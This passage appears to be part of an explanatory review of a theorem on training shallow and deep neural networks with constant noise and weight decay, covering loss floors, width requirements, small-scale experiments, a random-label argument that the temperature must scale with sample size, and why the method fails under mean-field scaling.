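The floor depends on the number of examples instead of the number of parameters. For n = 1,000 and β = 100,000, the shallow floor is about 0.01. The required width is about 10⁸, so a network with 100 inputs has about 10¹⁰ parameters. For that network, the quadratic formula d/(2β) would give an excess of about 50,000. Much of that excess can come from the penalty, which the new bound does not include.

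The required widths are far larger than those used in practice. A shallow network of width 2.5 billion that takes CIFAR-10 images as input would have nearly eight trillion weights, and lowering its floor to 0.01 would require a width 100 times larger. Deep networks need an extra factor of n in width because of the second derivatives of their outputs, though Tsipory and colleagues think this requirement may be too strict.

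Although the decay rate is independent of β, one cannot lower the temperature freely at a fixed width. The full shallow floor is about

β exp(−N/(βn log n)) + n/β.

For n = 1,000 and N = 10⁹, again with all constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.1 at β = 10,000. Doubling β halves the second term but raises the first from 0.005 to 14, because the noise is then too weak to keep badly conditioned parameters as rare as the proof requires.

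For shallow networks, switching off the noise and the weight decay after a time of order n/N, up to logarithmic factors, removes the floor on the loss. The loss then goes to zero with high probability if the number of inputs is far below √n. With n = 50,000 examples and ten inputs, the bound on the probability of failure is about 9 per cent, ignoring constants. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, far above √n ≈ 224, so they would require an even wider network.

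Existing guarantees for training without noise need less width than the new theorem. For shallow networks with the usual scaling, Song and co-authors proved in 2021 that a width of order n^(5/3) is enough; for n = 50,000, n^(5/3) is about 68 million. The new theorem therefore shows that fast convergence is possible with constant noise, but it does not show that noise makes optimisation easier.

### What the experiments measured

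Tsipory and colleagues tested the theory on ten images of handwritten digits, with β equal to 10n, 50n, 100n and infinity (no noise). They used a shallow tanh network of width 160,000, which satisfies the width condition if the constants in that condition equal 1. Even with so few examples, the runs took 20 hours on five graphics processors, mainly because tracking J required so much computation.

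The training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theory predicts. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between hidden-layer outputs stayed well above zero. The experiment used ten examples, so it could not test how the loss floor or the required width grows with n.

Tsipory and colleagues found that the direction of J changed substantially under noise, and they take this as evidence that training is not lazy. However, noise and weight decay would gradually replace the initial weights with new random ones even without data, so a change in J does not show that the network has learned useful features. Tsipory and colleagues also used the same random noise to train a version of the network linearised around its starting point. The parameters of the two models remained almost parallel, with a cosine distance of order 10⁻⁶. But at high enough noise the original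 network reached a lower loss than the linearised one, so the two did not make the same predictions.

A network with three hidden layers of width 10,000 gave similar results, except that J changed much faster. Both depth and width differed from the first experiment, so either could explain the faster change.

### Why β must be at least of order n

Because the theorem allows arbitrary labels, it also covers random ones, and this rules out a much smaller β. Harel and co-authors proved in 2025 that, under similar assumptions and with probability 1 − δ over the training set, the expected population loss exceeds the expected training loss by at most

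√( (βF₀ + log(n/δ))/(2n) ),

where F₀ is the mean initial training loss. If β grows more slowly than n, this difference goes to zero. But no network can predict random labels on new data, so the training loss must stay high too.

Suppose the labels are coin flips of ±1, so the population loss cannot fall below 0.5. With n = 50,000, β = 500, F₀ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.07, so the expected training loss stays above 0.43. At β = n, the bound on the difference exceeds 0.5 and the contradiction disappears. A theorem for smaller β would therefore need some assumption about the labels, for example that they follow a pattern the network can learn.

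### Failure under mean-field scaling

The method does not extend to the mean-field networks of the previous section. Under mean-field scaling, the initial output is of order 1/√N, and the weight-decay term in the floor becomes n²N²/β². This term is small only if β is at least of order nN, and controlling the NTK requires N to be at least of order βn. N would then have to be at least of order n²N, which is impossible for large n.

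Tsipory and colleagues suggest that this may be a limitation of the method itself. Their inequality carries favourable properties of the initial weights through training, whereas mean-field training is expected to succeed by creating new features that depend on the labels.
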